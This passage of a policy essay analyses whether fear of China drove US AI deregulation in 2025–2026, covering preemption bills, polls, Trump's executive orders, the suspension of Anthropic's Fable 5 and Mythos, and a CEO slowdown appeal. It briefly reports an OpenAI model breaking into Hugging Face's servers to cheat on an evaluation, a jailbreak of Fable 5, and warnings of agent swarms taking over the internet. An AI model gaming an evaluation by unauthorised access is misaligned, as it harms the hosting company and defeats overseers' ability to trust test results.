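Daniel Castro, who directs a centre at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, defended preemption after the vote. He told StateScoop that America was competing with countries like China that had "coordinated national strategies to dominate AI". There is a serious case for preemption. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules on how to build it effectively apply everywhere, though voters in the other 49 states had no say in them. A start-up, unlike a large company, may also be unable to pay lawyers to help it follow dozens of different laws. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying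 with 50 sets of regulation, PBS reported.

Castro repeated the argument after his side had lost, but this is only weak evidence that he believed it, since everyone expected another fight over preemption and technology companies help fund his think tank.

His case supports replacing state laws with a national one, but the moratorium offered no national law. Dorsey (2025) made this objection for the Heritage Foundation in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, arguing that preemption without federal standards lets AI companies escape accountability and makes America less competitive.

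### Preemption bills in 2026

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but gave up. Congress also dropped Banks's GAIN AI Act from the bill, so it declined both to loosen rules at home and to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The 2026 bills addressed Dorsey's objection by combining preemption with federal safety duties.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would override state laws on how AI models are developed, but not laws on how people use them. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as risks of killing or injuring more than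 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that states could no longer respond to new harms.

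In September, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

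The power to block a release would go further than anything in Biden's order. Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had described leaving state laws in force as a surrender to China. In September 2026 China was still a rival, but he was willing to discuss letting the federal government stop an American release. He still demanded that federal law override state laws, which suggests that he objected more to 50 sets of rules than to safety rules themselves. He may also have come to take the dangers more seriously, since he said he was working on biological and nuclear threats.

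China featured less in the arguments for these bills than in Cruz's 2025 campaign. Obernolte wanted the United States to "lead the world in AI" and Trahan wanted it to "set the global standard", but neither named China in the statements Roll Call quotes. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America "lose our edge to China". His warning applied to a much more drastic proposal than these bills, none of which would have stopped AI development.

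Congress did not act before the November elections. John Kennedy, a Republican senator who wanted companies to build a "kill switch" into AI, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill could not pass before the elections and probably could not pass in the weeks after them. After the elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the incoming Congress wanted to pass strict AI rules. Trump still preferred light regulation and could veto strict rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A federal law that replaces state rules would therefore probably need terms acceptable to both Trump and supporters of regulation.

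### What voters say when they have to choose

Most Americans want to win the AI race when a poll doesn't mention any trade-offs. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, which suggests the worry comes from people's general view of China.

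Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, and another 34 per cent thought it somewhat important. The total of 77 per cent is close to RAND's figure. The parties differed more than in most polls on AI safety, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats calling it extremely or very important. Only 12 per cent of all respondents thought America was ahead of China, and 36 per cent thought China was ahead.

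People's answers change when they have to choose between speed and rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup poll that offered this choice without mentioning China. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt used to continue his commission's work on competition with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want voters to prefer rules. Polls by Fox News (Balara, 2025) and Change Research (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*) did mention China. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between standards and no regulation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In an older poll, taken after the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after bringing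 up the threat from China.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result | Share for the lighter option, without the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025, US adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed | 10% |
| Balara, for Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | 20% |
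| Swartz, for Change Research | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules | Not published |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | 9% |
| America's New Majority Project | After 2022, Americans | Limit rapid AI development, or allow it | 66% limit, 19% allow; after the China prompt, 50% and 33% | 22%, then 40% |

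Support for speed was 10 per cent in Gallup's poll and 20 per cent in Fox's, which mentioned China. But America's New Majority Project got 22 per cent before it brought up China, so other differences in wording matter at least as much. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, and people may be reluctant to give up protection they think they have. Fox offered a "careful" approach, which few people would oppose. The AI Policy Institute's result hardly tests the race argument, because its description of the "no regulation" option didn't mention China.

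Poll questions on preemption vary even more. In June 2025 the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 people for TechNet, a technology trade group. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reported that 76 per cent preferred a single national policy after learning about AI development laws, while 24 per cent wanted states to make their own. A year later the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate until Congress passed a law, and 20 per cent would let them do so indefinitely. Many people could consistently prefer a national policy and still want state laws until one exists. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70 per cent of 1,022 voters polled in May 2025 opposed prohibiting state laws, but the question included a statement that a prohibition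 could weaken protections for children.

Concern about foreign rivals did not make Republican voters oppose AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans backed export controls on AI, compared with 61 per cent of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to want the government to test the most capable models for dangers to national security, by 65 per cent to 56 per cent. These are averages for each party, so the same people may not have wanted both. But the results are much closer to Hawley's combination of views than to Sacks's.

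The polls make it unlikely that Trump deregulated because voters wanted him to. In a poll from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent said too little. Polls can measure whether the race argument persuades voters, but not why Trump acted. A president might ignore public opinion because he fears China, because he dislikes regulation or because his donors do, and these results would be the same in each case.

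### Experiments that mention China

The best way to measure the effect of the China argument would be to warn a random half of respondents about China, then ask everyone the same question about safety rules. No published experiment seems to have done this. America's New Majority Project came close by polling the same people before and after a prompt about China. Support for rapid development rose by 14 points, while support for limits fell by 16. But the poll had no comparison group, and some respondents may have changed their answers because they guessed its purpose. Even if the whole shift was real, limits remained 17 points more popular than rapid development.

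GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports an experiment that assigned messages at random. Everyone read that an AI arms race was beginning between America and China. One group then read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, two groups read different warnings that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and a control group read nothing more. The researchers asked everyone whether America should spend more on military AI and whether it should cooperate with China on safety. The message about staying ahead changed people's answers little, but one of the war warnings reduced agreement with more military spending by 27 per cent, according to GovAI.

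That experiment was about weapons and cooperation, so people may not respond the same way on domestic safety rules. The control group had also read about the arms race, which may have hidden part of the effect of mentioning China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later experiment in seven countries, found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States, but it compared kinds of regulation and did not test warnings about China.

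In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women rate messages about AI as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some of the conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. That worry is close to the race argument, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They may have doubted that China would keep one. In the older poll by America's New Majority Project, 82 per cent of Republicans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI.

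## What happened in 2026 when company leaders and the president disagreed

In 2025 Trump, David Sacks and most of the big AI companies all wanted lighter rules, which makes it hard to tell whose reasons mattered. In 2026 they started to want different things. Trump cancelled, then signed, an order on testing new models. His officials took an American company's best models off the market, and he turned down an appeal from the heads of the leading AI labs to slow down. He then discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Washington.

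### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses drugs. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media.

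The order that Trump was going to sign on 21 May was much milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which companies could ask whether a model was powerful enough to need checking, and could choose to let the government examine it up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, had phoned him that morning. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the order's opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and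 in Vance's office. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressured the administration, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order.

Sacks told Trump that voluntary checks could become a licensing requirement, slow American releases and give China the lead. But he had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and, according to Kahn, had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the checks. He may have changed his mind.

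The only reason Trump gave reporters was that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. But a person familiar with the decision told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

The race argument was stronger against this draft than it had been against Biden's order. Biden's reporting requirement meant some paperwork for companies, whereas this draft could delay a model's release by up to 90 days. The American lead was also small. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. But companies could refuse the delay. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) also points out that a wait before release does little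 to slow research, because the developer can carry on with its next model.

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, began working to revive the order, and Sacks resisted. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that "winning the AI race means not only beating China but also clearing bureaucratic hurdles". If removing rules is part of winning, no fact about China could count in favour of a rule.

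Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House that it could not delay an order indefinitely. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles and Bessent met other officials on 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump agreed that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He signed the next day without a ceremony.

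*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the order and the May draft. The order shortened the 90 days to 30 and gave the commerce secretary a formal part in the consultations. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works for BGR, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

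The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not mention China. In it, the White House credits America's lead partly to a refusal to over-regulate and boasts of removing the previous administration's constraints on developers. In a social media post, the White House said it would not oversee all new models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Trump and his party had given the same two reasons for promising to repeal Biden's order.

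Between 21 May and 2 June, Trump's senior aides insisted on an order and the companies accepted a shorter review, while China remained as much of a rival as before. So fear of losing the lead was not strong enough to stop the order, although it may have helped to delay it by twelve days and shorten the review by sixty days. This favours the view that the China argument makes deregulation larger or easier but is not its main cause. Even this is uncertain, because companies would also want a shorter review for commercial reasons.

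### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing a voluntary scheme, the administration imposed something much harsher on Anthropic. On 9 June the company had publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its own researchers had "jailbroken" the model, or got around its safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the warning to Bessent first. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

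On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Some evidence suggests that officials had China in mind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two legal powers Lutnick used deals with exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Anthropic already barred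 users in China, and said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Fear of China also doesn't explain why British hospitals and companies had to lose access to the model.

The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic could explain the severity of the government crackdown. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. One source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* concluded that the White House wanted to send a message. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

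The technical case for the directive also looks weak. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was disproportionate. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export controls, disagreed. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it.

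The government probably wasn't acting only to punish Anthropic, because it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models, and OpenAI did. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. However, Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and it said the order gave no details of the danger.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Kessler later said companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the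 voluntary process.

Sacks had warned in May that voluntary checks might turn into a licensing regime. In June the administration came closer to such a regime than any previous administration had, and Sacks defended the decision, blaming Amodei for refusing to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and that he hoped Fable would return soon. Still, someone whose main fear was that government reviews would make America lose its lead should have been alarmed by the decision.

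It also damaged the export of the American technology stack, which Sacks and Sriram Krishnan saw as the way to win. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. By July Marco Rubio was instructing American diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch", according to Hajdari.

The suspension makes most sense as the work of officials who feared foreign misuse of AI rather than slow innovation. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group of officials who wanted tighter limits on frontier models because foreign adversaries could use them as weapons. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* called them "AI hawks" who wanted to keep the technology from China. Their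 fear of China led them to favour tighter limits, the opposite of Sacks's conclusion. This favours the mixed account, in which officials with different motives share power.

The hawks' influence had limits. As of July, the export bureau had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The administration was prepared to cut off Anthropic's customers in allied countries within hours, yet it held back from restricting more Chinese companies during a trade truce. If fear of China had been the main reason for the suspension, it should also have led to new restrictions on Chinese companies.

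### The September appeal and the replies

By the summer, many people who built AI were asking the government to slow its development. In July, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Later that month, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to develop the means to pace AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

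On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he proposed that companies slow down together, since one company acting alone would achieve too little. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and asked for a waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could cooperate on safety.

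Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments. Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also voiced support.

Trump answered the next day, during a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails", but accused unnamed "negative forces" of talking about things that would not happen.

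A day later Trump called Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him that the fears were a "hoax" (Compton (2026), in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*). He also suggested that attempts to slow AI were political or a Chinese scheme (The Straits Times (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). Huang was more careful. He praised the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but argued that the panic presented people with a false choice. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, took the call as a sign that the two men were rejecting such warnings more and more openly.

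This refusal is hard to explain if officials merely repeat what the leading AI companies want. Suppose Trump had a 10 per cent chance of refusing if he followed those companies, and an 80 per cent chance if he sincerely feared losing to China. The refusal would then multiply the odds of sincere fear over obedience by eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but the refusal is clearly evidence for sincere fear.

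However, the refusal would be about as likely under several other explanations as under sincere fear of China, so it is little evidence for fear over any of them. Trump may have been listening to Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down, or to investors with similar interests. Trump also owned Nvidia shares. He regarded AI as a source of economic growth, and an election was seven weeks away. Or he may just have been defending a position he had held since 2023.

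Trump's remarks are slightly more informative. He cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down, but a country that is ahead can slow down with less risk than one that is behind. Amodei had also proposed bringing China into the negotiations, which would address the worry that only America would stop. Trump did not respond to that proposal in the remarks that journalists quoted.

It is also hard to tell which of his two main claims mattered to him, because either would be enough for him to refuse a slowdown. In the earlier inequality, calling the dangers a hoax makes *b*, the harm that a rule prevents, close to zero. Saying that whoever wins AI wins makes *L*, the harm from each lost month, enormous. The claims can be consistent if AI is a decisive tool that never acts on its own, but someone who is sure that the danger is imaginary does not need China as a reason to ignore it.

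Sacks rejected the appeal as "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that would help them by holding back newer ones. Trump had opposed the same proposal for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Sacks has a point, because an antitrust waiver would let the largest laboratories coordinate with one another, and new rules might cost a small competitor more than they cost Anthropic. He also noted that the companies faced heavy liability if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack. But the executives could also have been frightened.

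Sacks also wrote that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening enough to want to slow down, he supported their "decision to be responsible", and they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of America's frontier models. If they slowed down by choice, China would gain as much time as if a law had made them do it. Someone who thought every month of the lead was vital should have urged them not to. Sacks was apparently content with the delay as long as the government had no part in it, which suggests that he objected more to regulation than to losing time. He may have been calling their bluff, confident that they would not really slow down. Even so, this remark is better evidence of his priorities than any of his statements about beating China, because a voluntary slowdown would give up some of the lead without adding regulation.

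The appeal also raises doubts about whether the companies had meant what they said about China. In March 2025 OpenAI had linked its requests for lighter rules to China, and eighteen months later Altman backed a slowdown even though America could lose its lead if China did not join. This is weak evidence that he was insincere in 2025, though critics could take it as proof. Someone who used the China argument only to help his company would be expected to drop it when it stopped helping, but a slowdown would probably cost OpenAI revenue. The danger had also grown, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown, so he could have sincerely changed his mind. Anthropic's change was smaller, since it had asked for more safety testing all along.

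### The summit with Xi

Less than two weeks after Amodei proposed negotiating with China, Xi arrived in Washington for a three-day summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the meeting as starting a dialogue on AI but leaving competition over technology unresolved. Neither side accepted binding limits on developing AI.

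The race argument depends on the claim that America can't slow down because China won't. Anyone who sincerely believes this has a reason to find out whether China would agree to slow down, since a deal both sides could verify would remove the problem. Bessent had at least planned to explore something similar. WIRED reported in June that his discussions with China about a joint framework had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy.

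A channel for incidents was a small result, but Beijing, as well as Trump, could have prevented a larger one. Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, according to Hajdari, and in July it had launched its own international AI organisation with 29 founding members, none of them major Western democracies. The outcome fits both explanations almost equally well, because a president who truly feared China might refuse limits if he expected it to cheat, and one who used China as an excuse would not want limits anyway.

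The summit is clearer evidence against taking Trump's September language literally. If he had believed that AI dangers were a hoax and that calls for caution were a Chinese scheme, he would have had little reason to agree with China's leader on a channel for AI emergencies. But he may have agreed out of courtesy, or because he gave up nothing by doing so.

### Reading 2026 back into 2025

These decisions came after the 2025 retreat, and by then Mythos had given officials a new danger to worry about. The people in charge had also changed. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), by June 2026 Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was the person continuing Sacks's and Krishnan's work inside the White House, and Bessent and Wiles had gained influence.

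Trump also had a record to defend by 2026. When he talked about the lead over China in May and September, he could have been giving his original reason or a justification he had got used to repeating.

Actions are a safer guide than words here. The table sets the measures of 2026 beside Biden's reporting duties.

| Measure | Longest likely delay | Compulsory? | What Trump or his officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
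| Biden's safety reports | About a week, on a generous estimate | Yes | Repealed them |
| Draft order, May 2026 | 90 days | No | Cancelled it, citing the lead over China |
| Signed order, June 2026 | 30 days | No | Signed it |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | About 18 days off the market | Yes | Imposed it, citing national security |

Both measures of June 2026 came after senior officials had become afraid of what a particular model could do. The length of the delay doesn't explain which measures Trump accepted, because he repealed Biden's reporting requirement and later accepted measures that could delay American models for longer. Whether a measure was compulsory doesn't explain it either, because his officials imposed the suspension by order.

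The clearest case is Bessent, who turned away from a hands-off policy partly because of threats to the systems that carry American payments, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. He still worried about China and wanted to "maintain our lead". Nobody of his rank is known to have argued for keeping the reports Biden had required in January 2025, so Trump's dislike of regulation met little resistance then.

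The policy therefore changed when fear of AI grew, while talk of beating China stayed much the same. Fear of China is a poor explanation for why policy differed between 2025 and 2026. But comparing the two years can't show whether that fear was necessary for the 2025 retreat, because it was present in both.
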